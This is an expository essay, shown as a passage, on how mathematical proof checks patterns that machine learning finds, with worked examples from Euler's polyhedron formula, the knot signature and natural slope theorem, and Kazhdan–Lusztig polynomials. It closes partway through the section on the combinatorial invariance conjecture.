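# Mathematical proof as a check on patterns found by machine learning

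## What a proof adds to a pattern in data

In machine learning, a computer program fits a rule to examples instead of following a rule that a person wrote. Researchers in pure mathematics use it mostly to look for patterns. They compute thousands or millions of examples of some object, such as a knot, train a program to predict one property of the object from others, and then try to work out what rule the program has found. Long before machine learning, Gauss and others computed tables of primes by hand, and those tables led to the prime number theorem. Now the rule may be inside a neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numbers, in a form that nobody can read directly. Since 2021, several such rules have led mathematicians to relations that none of them had noticed, and they have proved some of these.

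Researchers usually work out what a network has learned by recognising something familiar in it. If part of an image classifier responds to photographs of wheels, a researcher can look at the photographs and label that part "wheel". This method fails when the network has learned a pattern that nobody has named. The researcher then has a network that predicts well and numbers that match nothing in the textbooks, and cannot tell whether the pattern is a new fact or a quirk of the training examples.

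A test of a concept is familiarity-free if the judge need not have held the concept beforehand. Mathematical proof is such a test. Before anyone can attempt a proof, someone has to turn the pattern into a conjecture, a precise mathematical statement that people believe but have not proved, with every term defined. A proof then derives the statement from accepted axioms and earlier theorems for every case it covers, whereas a dataset contains only the cases that somebody computed. A reader can check a proof one step at a time. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, cite the philosopher Easwaran's term for this property, "transferability", which means that a relevant expert becomes convinced just by considering each of the steps. The expert has to know the field and the definitions, but need not have met the new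 concept before. A proof assistant, which is software that checks proofs written in a logical language, needs no familiarity with the concept at all.

### From examples to a conjecture

*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual route from data to conjecture. The paper was a collaboration between the company DeepMind and mathematicians at Oxford and Sydney. Researchers first use supervised learning, training a network on pairs of inputs and correct answers until its own answers come close. The trained network computes a learned function, an input-output rule that people may not be able to describe. To test whether the network has done more than memorise examples, the researchers measure held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training. If this beats chance, they conclude that there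 is a relation to look for. A poor score is weaker evidence against a relation, since one may exist but be too complicated for the model.

The next step is attribution, which scores how much each input affects the prediction. Davies and colleagues use gradient saliency, which measures how far the output moves when an input changes slightly. Mathematicians look first at the inputs with high scores and try to write down an explicit definition or formula (a reconstructed concept) that does the same job as the learned function. They may repeat this cycle several times before they have a conjecture they think is worth proving. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the same cycle and its later use on affine Deligne–Lusztig varieties, a family of objects in algebraic geometry.

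The researchers choose which examples to generate by a rule called the sampling distribution. Davies and colleagues state that what they learn from the network holds only for that distribution, not for the whole space of objects.

### Counting the faces of a solid

Their own illustration uses a well-known relation, which makes the parts of the cycle easy to follow. A convex polyhedron is a solid with flat faces and no dents or holes. For each such solid, a model receives the number of vertices V, the number of edges E, the volume and the surface area, and is trained to predict the number of faces F. The exact answer is F = E − V + 2. A cube has 12 edges and 8 vertices, so it has 12 − 8 + 2 = 6 faces.

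If a model had learned this rule exactly, its attributions would be easy to interpret: the gradients for V, E, volume and area would be −1, 1, 0 and 0. One more vertex lowers the prediction by one, one more edge raises it by one, and volume and area have no effect. Someone who had never heard of the formula could drop volume and area, refit on V and E alone, and read off the coefficients and the constant 2. Davies and colleagues concede that older data-driven methods would also find such a simple relation.

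Leonhard Euler found his formula for solids without machine learning, though he too worked from examples, including prisms and pyramids. According to *An elementary proof of Euler formula using Cauchy's method* (2020), he announced it in a letter to Goldbach of 14 November 1750. He admitted at first that he had no strict proof, but thought the formula's agreement with so many cases left no doubt that it held for any solid. The philosopher Lakatos (1963) opens *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, his classroom dialogue about the formula, with this admission.

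The formula F = E − V + 2 does not hold for every solid. One counterexample is a picture frame made of four wooden bars, mitred at the corners and bevelled so that the front and back of each bar slope. Each bar has a front, a back, an outer side and an inner side, so the frame has 16 faces. It has four rims (outer and inner, front and back) with four corners each, so it has 16 vertices. The rims have 16 edges in total, and four more edges join them at each of the four mitred corners, which makes 32 edges. The formula predicts 32 − 16 + 2 = 18 faces, two more than the frame has.

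A model that had learned the rule from convex solids would also answer 18. Its held-out accuracy would be perfect, because the held-out solids came from the same distribution as the training solids, and adding another billion convex polyhedra would change neither the answer nor the accuracy. Davies and colleagues therefore suggest shifting the sampling distribution towards regions where counterexamples seem likely. In their own work on a knot quantity called the natural slope, specially constructed knots were counterexamples to a conjecture that several large datasets had supported.

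The frame is one of several awkward solids, and they do not all fail in the same way.

| Solid | V | E | F | E − V + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Octahedron | 6 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Bevelled picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 18 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped cavity | 16 | 24 | 12 | 10 |
| Small cube glued to the middle of a larger cube's face | 16 | 24 | 11 | 10 |
| Picture frame with flat front and back | 16 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

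The flat-fronted frame in the last row fits the formula only because its errors cancel. It has one ring-shaped face at the front and another at the back. The tunnel shifts the total by two in one direction, and each ring-shaped face shifts it by one in the other. Someone who sampled only flat frames would find the formula confirmed on solids with a hole through them.

### How the counterexample changes the definition

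The formula is false for some solids with flat faces, so no proof can cover all of them. Lakatos's dialogue is largely about what has to change before a proof becomes possible.

One pupil refuses to count the frame as a polyhedron, and produces a new definition each time a classmate finds another counterexample. Lakatos calls this monster-barring, and his footnotes show that real mathematicians did it. In 1890 E. de Jonquières excluded the frame on the ground that any plane through a point in the tunnel cuts the solid in two separate polygons. Taken to its limit, this tactic defines a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. Bağçe and Başkent (2009) go through the dialogue's solids one by one in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, and object that such a definition satisfies the conjecture trivially and explains nothing.

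It is more productive to go back to the attempted proof and find the step that the counterexample breaks. The attempt in the dialogue comes from Cauchy, who published it in 1811. If the cube is hollow and made of thin rubber, one face can be cut out and the rest stretched flat on a blackboard. That leaves 8 vertices, 12 edges and 5 faces, and 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. Drawing a diagonal across each of the five faces adds five edges and five faces, so the total is still 8 − 17 + 10 = 1. The triangles are then removed one by one from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or one vertex, two edges and one face, so the total doesn't change. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The total was therefore 1 all along, and putting back the missing face makes it 2.

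The picture frame fails at the first step of the proof. With one face removed, the rest will not lie flat without tearing because the frame, as Bağçe and Başkent put it, can only inflate into a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) and never into a sphere. So the statement must cover only polyhedra whose surface inflates into a sphere. The small cube on top of the large one meets this condition but fails at the second step, because a single diagonal cannot divide a ring-shaped face in two. The statement must also require that no face has a hole in it. Convex polyhedra meet both conditions, but one of the pupils finds a gap in the argument even for them. Removing triangles in a careless order can leave the cube's network as two separate triangles, for which the total is 2. A complete proof must also show that a safe order always exists.

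The result is a concept that the data did not contain. The pupils coined "Eulerian" merely for solids that obey the formula, but *lakatos as dialectical realist* (2009), a blog post on the dialogue, remarks that the word did pick out a class worth marking off, the polyhedra that are topologically spheres. The flat frame shows that this also requires the condition on faces. The narrowing also led to a wider theorem. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits Poincaré with proving in 1895 that V − E + F = 2 − 2g, where g is the number of holes. For the bevelled frame, g is 1 and 16 − 32 + 16 is 0.

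How far the single case of polyhedra supports Lakatos's general view of concept formation is debatable. He described the dialogue as a "distilled" history and put the real history in the footnotes. The blog post favors changing concepts for good reason but expresses doubt that such changes come about through proofs and refutations. Aggarwal and colleagues add that a pattern detected from data was central in this case, which is perhaps unusual in mathematics. That is normal for patterns that come out of neural networks, so the polyhedra are a better guide here than they may be to mathematics at large.

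### True, used, worth having

A proof can establish that a pattern found by a network is true, but not that the network used the pattern or that the concept is worth having. These three questions are easy to confuse because a yes to one tends to sound like a yes to the others.

Suppose the training set had contained only convex solids with triangular faces. Every triangle has three edges and every edge belongs to two faces, so 3F = 2E, and a network could answer with F = 2E/3 and ignore the vertices. It could also use F = 2V − 4 and ignore the edges. Both rules agree with F = E − V + 2 on all such solids, so held-out accuracy on them cannot distinguish the three. On a cube, the three rules give 8, 12 and 6. The proof of Euler's formula for convex polyhedra holds whichever rule the network computes, so it cannot show which one that is. Finding out requires evidence about the network, such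 as its attribution scores, its predictions on solids where the rules differ, or a study of the model-internal concept, the pattern in its activations or weights that produces its answers. Training a new model on fewer inputs also helps, though it shows that those inputs are enough, not that the original network relied on them.

Whether a concept is worth having is harder to pin down. V + F = E + 2 and V − E + F = 2 are equivalent, so a proof of one proves the other. But according to Aggarwal and colleagues, only the alternating sum really suggests the topology behind the formula, and even Euler missed this. Choosing what to count was also an achievement. Lakatos points out that Descartes, about a century before Euler, had two facts about angles, faces and corners that together yield the formula, but did not combine them because he was not thinking in terms of edges. Euler had to invent a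 word for "edge". The model in the illustration by Davies and colleagues receives the number of edges as an input, so a person has already chosen to count edges before training starts.

In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, Asvin G. (2025) proposes that a concept is good to the extent that it raises the information gained per unit of search. His example is the problem of covering a chessboard with dominoes after two opposite corners have been removed. Each failed arrangement gives almost no information about the others. Colouring the squares and counting each colour shows that no arrangement can work, because every domino covers one square of each colour and the board has 30 of one and 32 of the other. He also asks for breadth, since a concept that helps with only one problem is closer to a trick. This seems a sensible account of what mathematicians want, but the criterion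 is much less definite than a proof, and applying it to a new concept requires using the concept for some time.

Weatherall and Wolfson argue that correctness, meaning that one could translate a proof into a formal proof system, is neither necessary nor sufficient for the proof to have epistemic value, and that generating correct proofs does not in itself contribute to mathematics. They draw on a thought experiment by the philosopher Rav, in which an oracle can tell whether any proposition is true, and this ruins mathematics because new concepts come out of the search for proofs. One can doubt that the oracle would ruin mathematics and still accept that its verdicts would not settle a concept's value.

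Aggarwal and colleagues built an AI system that poses its own conjectures and tries to prove them. They consider mathematical interest very hard to spot and impossible to define, especially in new ideas, so they chose a benchmark that avoids the difficulty. Their system had to recover homology, an algebraic way of counting the holes in a shape, from data about polyhedra. It did so, within limits they acknowledge, but they could judge this a success only because topologists have had the concept for more than a century.

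## The knot signature and the natural slope

Davies and colleagues also applied their method to knots, where they suspected a relation but, unlike with Euler's formula, did not know what it was. They proved a theorem, which a reader can compare with the network's output.

### Two kinds of invariant

A knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled piece of string with its ends glued together. Two loops are the same knot if one can be moved into the shape of the other without cutting the string or passing it through itself. Every knot has infinitely many drawings, so it is often hard to tell whether two drawings show the same one. Knot theorists therefore compute invariants, quantities that are the same for every drawing of a given knot. Drawings with different values must show different knots, but different knots can also share a value. For example, the Conway knot, which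 has 11 crossings, shares a standard invariant called the Alexander polynomial with an unknotted ring. Mihajlovic and Michieletto (2026) note in *Shortcut learning in geometric knot classification* that neither can be deformed into the other.

Knot tables order knots by the number of crossings in their simplest drawing, so 6₁ is the first six-crossing knot listed. Labels for larger knots include a letter, such as "a" for alternating. The label 12a52 means number 52 among the 12-crossing alternating knots, whose string passes alternately over and under.

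The signature is an algebraic invariant. Any knot forms the edge of some two-sided surface, much as a bent wire loop can carry a soap film. To compute the signature, one chooses a basic set of closed loops on the surface and, for every pair, counts how many times one loop winds around a copy of the other that sits just above the surface. These counts form a square matrix. Adding this matrix to its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) gives a symmetric matrix, and the signature σ is the number of its positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones. For the trefoil, the simplest nontrivial knot, a suitable surface gives a symmetric matrix with rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2). Its eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so σ = −2, and the mirror image of the knot has σ = 2. For the figure-eight knot, the rows are (−2, 1) and (1, 2), which give one positive and one negative eigenvalue,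 so σ = 0. The symmetric matrix always has even size and no zero eigenvalue, so the signature of a knot is always even. Topologists care about the signature partly because half its absolute value is a lower limit on the number of handles in any surface in four-dimensional space that has the knot as its edge.

Hyperbolic invariants describe the space around a knot, called its complement. For most knots in the tables, this space has a natural geometry of constant negative curvature, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. These knots are called hyperbolic, and they include all but 32 of the 1,701,936 knots with up to 16 crossings, according to *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (Craven, Hughes and colleagues, 2022). A theorem of Mostow says a complement has at most one such geometry, so any length or volume in it is an invariant of the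 knot.

The two kinds of invariant come from different parts of mathematics, and topologists had found few connections between them. The best known, the volume conjecture, links the hyperbolic volume to a family of algebraic invariants called the coloured Jones polynomials. Grünbaum (2022), in *Narrowing the Gap Between Combinatorial and Hyperbolic Knot Invariants via Deep Learning*, calls it one of the most mysterious conjectures in the field.

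### From a dozen measurements to one number

Davies and colleagues guessed that the hyperbolic geometry of a knot might predict its signature. They chose the signature because topologists understand it well, a computer can calculate it even for large knots, and its values are whole numbers. They calculated the signature and about a dozen geometric measurements for about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings, taken from an existing census, and for about a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings.

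Their network had three hidden layers of 300 units each and classified knots by signature, with each possible value as a separate category. On held-out knots it was right 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%. It was never off by more than 2, the smallest possible error because signatures are even.

To find out which measurements mattered, they took the gradient of the network's error with respect to each input and averaged its size over the whole dataset. They repeated this over ten retrainings, with different random starts and different divisions of the data. Three inputs stood out, and a new network given only these three did as well as the original.

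All three describe the shape of the knot's cusp. If we treat the knot as a thin tube, a meridian is a loop that goes once around the tube the short way, and a longitude is a loop on the tube that runs once along the whole knot with no net winding around it. If we inflate the tube, measuring in the hyperbolic geometry, until it touches itself, the region it fills is the maximal cusp. The cusp's surface is a torus that is flat in this geometry, so cutting it along a meridian and a longitude lets it unroll into a parallelogram. If we place the parallelogram on the complex plane with one corner at 0 and the longitude along the positive real axis, the longitude ends at a positive real number λ and the meridian at a complex number μ. The three inputs were λ, the real part of μ and the imaginary part of μ.

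From there the mathematicians worked out the rest themselves. They combined the three numbers into one, the natural slope, which measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. Start on the meridian and walk at right angles to it, along the knot, until you reach the meridian again. You have travelled one longitude minus some number s of meridians, and s is the natural slope. It need not be a whole number, because you may come back to a different point of the meridian. As a formula,

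slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ·Re(μ)/|μ|².

Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) list the numbers for two example knots and give the proofs in a companion paper, *The Signature and Cusp Geometry of Hyperbolic Knots*. The knot 6₁ has λ = 3.9279 and μ = 0.7237 + 1.0160i, so its slope, λ·Re(μ)/|μ|², is 2.8426/1.5560, or about 1.83. Its signature is 0. The knot 12a52 has λ = 27.7228 and μ = −1.2838 + 0.5145i, so its slope is −35.5905/1.9129, or about −18.6. This is roughly twice its signature of −8. The slope is also roughly twice the signature for 12n242, a much-studied knot with 12 crossings.

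| Knot | Signature σ | 2σ | Natural slope | Gap between 2σ and slope | Half the slope, to the nearest even integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6₁ | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 12a52 | −8 | −16 | −18.6 | 2.6 | −10 |
| 12n242 | −8 | −16 | −18.2 | 2.2 | −10 |

The last column gives a crude estimate of the signature from the slope, which is off by one step for two of these three knots. A linear model that Davies and colleagues fitted to the slope alone was right for 78% of knots, the same accuracy as the network that used all the measurements.

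### A conjecture that fitted the data and was false

The gap between 2σ and the slope seemed to be under control, and the natural guess was that it could grow only in proportion to the hyperbolic volume of the complement, vol(K). The first conjecture was that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁·vol(K) + c₂.

Several large datasets, drawn from different distributions, supported it.

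Strictly speaking, no finite list of knots can refute this kind of statement, because some pair of constants is large enough for any such list. Refuting it takes an infinite family of knots in which the gap outgrows every multiple of the volume. Davies and colleagues suspected where such a family might be. They generated about 36,000 knots by closing braids of four to six strands, in which neighbouring strands twisted around each other several times in a row, and these knots broke the conjecture.

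The companion paper gives a general construction that starts with a hyperbolic knot and a ring encircling three of its strands, all running in the same direction. The construction cuts the three strands where they pass through the ring, gives the bundle q full twists, and rejoins them. For a suitable starting knot and a large q, the twisting has a predictable effect on the signature and the natural slope.

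The knot's original longitude, a curve that runs alongside it, winds around the knot nine more times for each full twist, because each of the curve's three strands goes around each of the knot's three strands. After q full twists, the new longitude therefore differs from the original by 9q meridians. The shape of the torus hardly changes, so the natural slope moves by about −9q. Twice the signature moves by only about −8q, so the gap between them grows like q. The volume stays below a fixed limit, since the geometry of the complement approaches that of the space around the knot and the ring together. At 1,000 twists, the slope is near −9,000 and twice the signature is near −8,000, while the volume has barely changed.

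Twisting an even number n of parallel strands does not produce counterexamples, because the slope and twice the signature both change by about −n²q and the gap between them stays bounded. Testing only even values of n would therefore not have shown that the conjecture was false.

The big datasets understandably missed this. A full twist of three strands takes six crossings in a drawing, so a knot with 16 crossings has room for two, which together add about 2 to the gap. A random drawing with 80 crossings has room for 13, but a random process would very rarely arrange its crossings that way.

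Davies, Juhász and colleagues had also conjectured from a scatter plot that whenever the signature is large compared with the square root of the volume, it has the same sign as the real part of μ. They disproved this with the same method, using two rings, one around two strands with 17q twists and one around three strands with −8q twists. The slope is then about −4·17q + 9·8q = 4q, and the signature is about −2·17q + 4·8q = −2q. The real part of μ always has the same sign as the slope, so for large q its sign differs from that of the signature.

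### The theorem and its proof

To repair the statement they needed a quantity that registers heavy twisting. The injectivity radius, inj(K), is roughly the largest radius such that a ball of that size fits around every point outside the maximal cusp without running into itself. It is small when the complement contains a very short closed loop, and heavy twisting creates one near the ring. The theorem is that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

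|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c·vol(K)·inj(K)⁻³.

The twisted knots satisfy this bound because their injectivity radius shrinks as q grows, which raises the right-hand side. For most knots in the data, the injectivity radius is not particularly small, even when the volume is large.

A refined version does not use the injectivity radius. It subtracts a correction from half the slope for each short closed geodesic (a loop that is locally as short as possible) that links the knot an odd number of times. The result differs from the signature by at most a constant times the volume. Each correction comes from the signature of a torus knot (a knot that lies on a torus) chosen to match how the geometry twists around that geodesic. The restriction to odd linking numbers fits the case of the rings, where the loop around three strands needs a correction and the loop around two does not.

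The proof of the main theorem has three stages.

1. Scatter points through the complement, outside the cusp, keeping them at least a certain fraction of inj(K) apart, until no more will fit. Assign to each point the region that lies nearest to it, and cut the regions into tetrahedra. Small balls around the points do not overlap, so the number of points is at most the total volume divided by the volume of one ball. The number of tetrahedra is therefore at most a constant times vol(K)·inj(K)⁻³, which is where the right-hand side of the theorem comes from.
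2. Let n be the even integer nearest to the slope, and draw on the torus the curve that follows the longitude minus n meridians. Because n is even, this curve is the edge of a surface in the complement, though possibly a one-sided surface like a Möbius band. It is possible to arrange the surface so that it meets each tetrahedron in at most one triangle or four-sided piece. If there are few tetrahedra, the surface must be simple.
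3. Apply a theorem that Gordon and Litherland published in 1978, which gives the signature of a knot from any surface that the knot bounds, one-sided or not. In this case it gives σ(K) = σ(G) + n/2, where G is a symmetric matrix built from loops on the surface. Hence 2σ(K) − n = 2σ(G). The signature of a matrix cannot exceed its size, the size of G depends on how complicated the surface is, and n is within 1 of the slope.

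The theorem guarantees a constant c without giving its value. Davies, Juhász and colleagues found that the smallest constant that worked for every knot they computed was about 0.234, and they conjecture that 0.3 is always enough, though nobody has proved it. Multiplying out the estimates in the first stage of their proof gives a constant of around a trillion, so the resulting bound is useless in practice for any single knot. The theorem's content is that one constant works for infinitely many knots.

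They also conjecture a tighter bound for typical knots, with the square root of the volume in place of the volume. The share of knots that satisfy it would tend to 100% as the number of crossings grows. It cannot hold for all knots, because the twisting construction gives counterexamples, and for typical knots they offer only a heuristic argument and data.

The theorem has consequences for Dehn surgery, which cuts out the tube around a knot and glues it back differently to produce a new three-dimensional space. Topologists label the regluings with fractions. For a hyperbolic knot nearly every regluing gives a hyperbolic space, and the theorem confines the exceptions to a range around −2σ. For 12n242, leaving aside the regluing that gives back ordinary space, the exceptions are 16, 17, 18, 37/2, 19 and 20, while −2σ is 16 and the negative of the slope is about 18.2. Davies, Juhász and colleagues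 believe that nobody had noticed this clustering before. From the theorem they also obtain a lower limit on the complexity of the surfaces that a knot bounds in four dimensions, apparently the first to come from hyperbolic geometry.

### What the theorem is about

The theorem relates the signature, the natural slope, the volume and the injectivity radius. Davies, Juhász and colleagues reconstructed the concept of natural slope from what the network had learned, but their proof concerns only the concept and does not depend on the network.

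The first conjecture was false, but the network was still right on 78% of its held-out knots. The network could not have been an exact rule for all knots, because it can only predict signature values that occur in its training data. A knot with 100 full twists in three strands has a signature near −400, far outside the range in the census or among the random knots. The theorem holds for such a knot, but the network must get its signature wrong.

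What the network itself computed is a separate question, as it was with the polyhedra. The evidence is that its gradients pointed to three inputs, and that those three were enough to train an equally good model. The equal scores do not show, as Davies and colleagues conclude, that the slope captures all the information about the signature that the original network had extracted. Two predictors that are each right 78% of the time could disagree on as many as 44% of knots, if their mistakes fall on different knots. Comparing their predictions knot by knot would test the claim, as would checking whether the network's answer stays fixed when λ and μ change but the slope does not. The gradients are also weaker evidence than they may seem. Geordie Williamson, a co-author of the 2021 *Nature* paper, warns in a footnote to his 2023 survey, *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?*,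 that this kind of saliency is apparently "very brittle in real-world applications".

None of this weakens the theorem. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, how someone came by an idea, from the context of justification, the reasons for accepting it. Duede (2022) uses this distinction in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* to argue that an opaque network can lead scientists to results they are fully entitled to believe, provided the justification comes from elsewhere. *Rigor with Machine Learning from Field Theory to the Poincaré Conjecture* (Gukov, Halverson and Ruehle, 2024) makes a similar case for mathematics and physics, with conjecture generation as one way a method without rigour can produce a rigorous result. The knot theorem fits this description well. The argument justifies believing the theorem, but it does not help someone who wants to know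 what the network had learned, because that question is about the network itself.

### Was the neural network necessary?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the *Nature* paper critically in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021). He divides the knot project into eleven steps and finds that machine learning was used in only two of them, to train the network and to narrow its inputs to three. Mathematicians chose the candidate invariants, invented the slope, framed both conjectures, thought of the braids and found the proof. Specialised non-AI software generated the datasets, which Davis suspects was the harder computation.

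His main objection is to the use of deep learning, which does best on images and text, where there are thousands of low-level inputs and no small subset decides the answer. This problem had nearly three million examples but only twelve inputs, three of which mattered. The underlying formula is also simple. If μ = a + bi, then σ ≈ λa/(2(a² + b²)). He finds it hard to see why anyone would choose a network with 200,000 parameters, and thinks that conventional statistics would probably have sufficed. He also objects to the claim that the network guided the mathematicians' intuition. In his view, it helped them reject many possible conjectures and pick out a few worth studying, and no teacher would try to give students an intuition by announcing that a pattern holds in some percentage of a million cases. He adds that everyone involved had an incentive to play up the AI, because the AI brought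 the fame.

Davis found the other half of the paper, on Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials in representation theory, quite impressive, and the knot theory half much less so. His remark about ordinary statistics does not apply to the representation theory work, because the inputs were enormous graphs and the relation was complicated. Analysis of the network also picked out a feature that the mathematicians had not expected. He still saw this work as an extension of the experimental mathematics of earlier decades, and stressed how much expert knowledge had gone into designing the network and preparing its data. He said that he knew little about knot theory and was not judging the theorems as mathematics.

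The mathematicians' own account of the knot work gives him some support. Davies, Juhász and colleagues write that they began with scatter plots, an ordinary statistical tool, comparing several four-dimensional invariants with several hyperbolic ones. The strongest and most surprising correlation, they write, was between the signature and the real part of μ. But elsewhere in the same paper they credit machine learning with this observation, and Williamson's survey credits saliency analysis with discovering the whole relation, so the published accounts do not quite agree on what came first.

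However, the real part of μ is only one ingredient of the slope, and its relation to the signature is not a straight line. Grünbaum points out that a plot will reveal a curved relation between two variables, but with many variables there is no obvious picture to draw, and a network's low error on test data is then the same sort of evidence as a visible pattern would be. Twelve variables is a modest number, though, and some older methods can also handle curved relations. Still, nobody had found the connection with older methods, even though the field has large public databases of invariants. Davies, Juhász and colleagues mention that KnotInfo, the standard online table, gives the real part of μ without its sign for knots with up to 12 crossings, which may be part of the reason. A plot made from that table would have put knots with positive and negative signatures on top of each other.

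*KAN* (2024) came closest to testing Davis's claim. It introduced a type of network that adjusts a whole curve on each connection instead of a single number, and applied it to the signature problem. The smallest version combined 17 measurements into one intermediate number and used it to predict one of 14 signature values. It had about 200 parameters and was right 81.6% of the time, against 78% for the original network, and it too depended mainly on μ. This supports Davis's claim about the size of the model, and suggests that the original network had not used all the information in the measurements. It does not show that a statistician in 2020 would have found the relation, because by 2024 researchers already knew that one existed.

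Williamson's survey, which does not mention Davis, concludes that deep learning has so far helped with the more intuitive parts of mathematics, such as spotting patterns and deciding where counterexamples might lie, and that nobody should expect it to work out of the box. Although Williamson uses the word "intuitive", which Davis objects to, his assessment of deep learning is fairly close to Davis's. Davis seems mostly right about the knot result. The network was a quick way to find out which three columns of a table to think about, but other methods could probably have found them too.

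### Later searches for relations between invariants

Craven and colleagues automated the search. They took 53 invariants from KnotInfo and trained a separate network for each of nearly 200,000 combinations of one, two or three inputs and an output. Some of the relations they found were already theorems, while others have no known explanation. A network given the Jones polynomial, an algebraic invariant, predicted ε, a number from the much newer theory of knot Floer homology. Its accuracy was 96%, against 47% for always guessing the most common value.

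It predicted a related number, τ, with 89% accuracy against 29%. When Craven and colleagues instead gave the network only the polynomial's value at −0.7 + 0.1i, the accuracy rose to 94%. One value of a polynomial cannot contain more information than the whole polynomial, so the network must have scored lower with the full version because it is harder to learn from. This is a good reason not to treat a network's accuracy as a measure of how much one invariant determines another.

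They also watch for mundane explanations. The Jones polynomial predicted another invariant, the Turaev genus, with 91% accuracy, but its span (the difference between its highest and lowest powers) did nearly as well alone. In their dataset the span correlates with the number of crossings, which could explain the result without any deep connection. Telling a deep relation from a mundane one requires a precise statement to prove, and nobody has written one down for most of these correlations.

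For one earlier discovery there is a formula. Networks had predicted the hyperbolic volume from the Jones polynomial to within about 3%, and Craven, Jejjala and Kar, as Grünbaum recounts, simplified what one of them did to

vol(K) ≈ a·log(|J(e^{3πi/4})| + b) − c,

where J is the Jones polynomial and a, b and c are fitted numbers. This can never become an exact theorem, because some knots have the same Jones polynomial and different volumes. Any theorem here would need an error term, as the one for the slope does, and someone would have to find out what controls the error.

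Other researchers train networks without choosing an output. *KAN*'s unsupervised experiment trained 200 networks, each from a different random start, to find any dependence among 18 variables, including the signature. *Singularity Formation* (2026), which reviews the results, lists three groups of dependent variables, one of which relates the signature to the cusp. The relations it singles out were already known, so its readers could tell that they were real.

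Much recent work uses the shape of the string as the input. *Writhe-Based Polymer Link Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026), for example, trains a network to recognise how loops of polymer link together, using either the coordinates of the curves or their writhe, a measure of how much a curve coils around itself. Several earlier networks had classified knots from coordinates with more than 99% accuracy, which raised hopes that they had learned an unknown invariant.

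Mihajlovic and Michieletto argue that the high scores in those studies do not show that networks can learn topology, though they do not claim that networks cannot. The training knots came from simulations of molecular motion, which produce only a narrow range of shapes. Within that range, quantities such as the size of the curve or its total writhe can reveal the knot type, even though neither is an invariant, since stretching or coiling a loop does not change the knot. Mihajlovic and Michieletto measured how much such quantities reveal about the knot type, then wrote software that samples knots across a much wider range of shapes. Networks that had done very well on the simulated knots did worse on the new ones.

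No proof could confirm what such a network learns, because a rule based on size is false as a statement about knots. The signature experiment could not fail this way, because its inputs were invariants and any function of invariants is also an invariant. A biased sample of knots could still distort its results, as the twisted knots showed.

*On knot detection via picture recognition* (2025) proposes a more cautious approach, in which a network would reconstruct a knot's drawing from a photograph and an ordinary program would then calculate the invariants from the drawing. The network could still misread a crossing, but this would produce a wrong drawing of one knot rather than a false rule about all knots.

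## Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials and the hypercube decomposition

In the half of the paper that impressed Davis, Davies and colleagues turned from knots to representation theory. Mathematicians had suspected for about forty years that a certain kind of graph determines a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, but nobody knew a rule for getting from the graph to the polynomial. A network that predicted the polynomial well might contain such a rule. The project produced a proven formula and a stronger, unproven statement that would settle the old conjecture for permutations if true.

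### Permutations and the Bruhat graph

A permutation is an ordering of the numbers 0 to n − 1, such as 2301. The n! permutations form the symmetric group Sₙ. An inversion is a pair of numbers with the larger to the left of the smaller, and the length of a permutation is its number of inversions. So 0123 has length 0, 0213 has length 1 and 2301 has length 4.

The Bruhat graph of Sₙ has a node for every permutation. An arrow joins two permutations, from the longer to the shorter, if swapping two numbers turns one into the other. A single swap can change the length by more than one. For example, an arrow runs from 210, which has length 3, to 012, which has length 0. If a path of arrows leads from y to x, then x is below y in Bruhat order. The interval [x, y] contains x, y and every permutation between them, with all the arrows among these. An unlabelled interval is the same graph without the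 names on its nodes.

Intervals get large quickly. The whole of S₉ is a single interval with 362,880 nodes, each with 36 edges.

### The combinatorial invariance conjecture

In 1979 David Kazhdan and George Lusztig defined a polynomial P(x, y) for each pair of permutations x and y. It has one variable, q, and whole-number coefficients, and it is nonzero exactly when x is below or equal to y. Their definition covers all Coxeter groups, a family of groups generated by reflections, of which the symmetric groups are the most familiar. In several important cases these polynomials control the structure of irreducible representations, the building blocks in the theory of linear symmetry. In geometry, each permutation y has a shape called a Schubert variety, and P(x, y) describes how far that shape is from being smooth near a point that corresponds to x.

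The usual way to calculate the polynomials starts at the identity permutation (0123 in S₄) and works outwards, one swap of neighbours at a time. Each step may depend on any of the earlier results, including polynomials for pairs outside the interval. The calculation is tedious by hand, but a computer with enough memory can produce billions of polynomials, which suits machine learning.

Lusztig, in about 1983, and Matthew Dyer, in 1987, independently proposed the combinatorial invariance conjecture, that P(x, y) depends only on the unlabelled interval. It would be surprising if this were true, because the calculation just described uses both the names of the permutations and information from outside the interval. One part of the conjecture had been proved by the 1990s, namely that P(x, y) = 1 exactly when every node of the interval has the same number of edges.

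The first polynomials other than 1 appear in S₄. Davies and colleagues write that they first appear in S₅, but their companion paper, *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (Blundell, Buesing and colleagues, 2021), gives two examples in S₄, the intervals from 0213 to 2301 and from 1032 to 3120. Both have one node at the bottom, four above it, four above those and one at the top, and the eight nodes in the middle form a ring. Mathematicians call this shape the 4-crown. The conjecture predicts that the two intervals have the same polynomial, and both have 1 + q.

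By 2021 mathematicians had proved the combinatorial invariance conjecture for lower intervals, which start at the identity, and for a few other classes. The general case was harder partly because intervals with interesting polynomials are usually too big to understand by drawing them.

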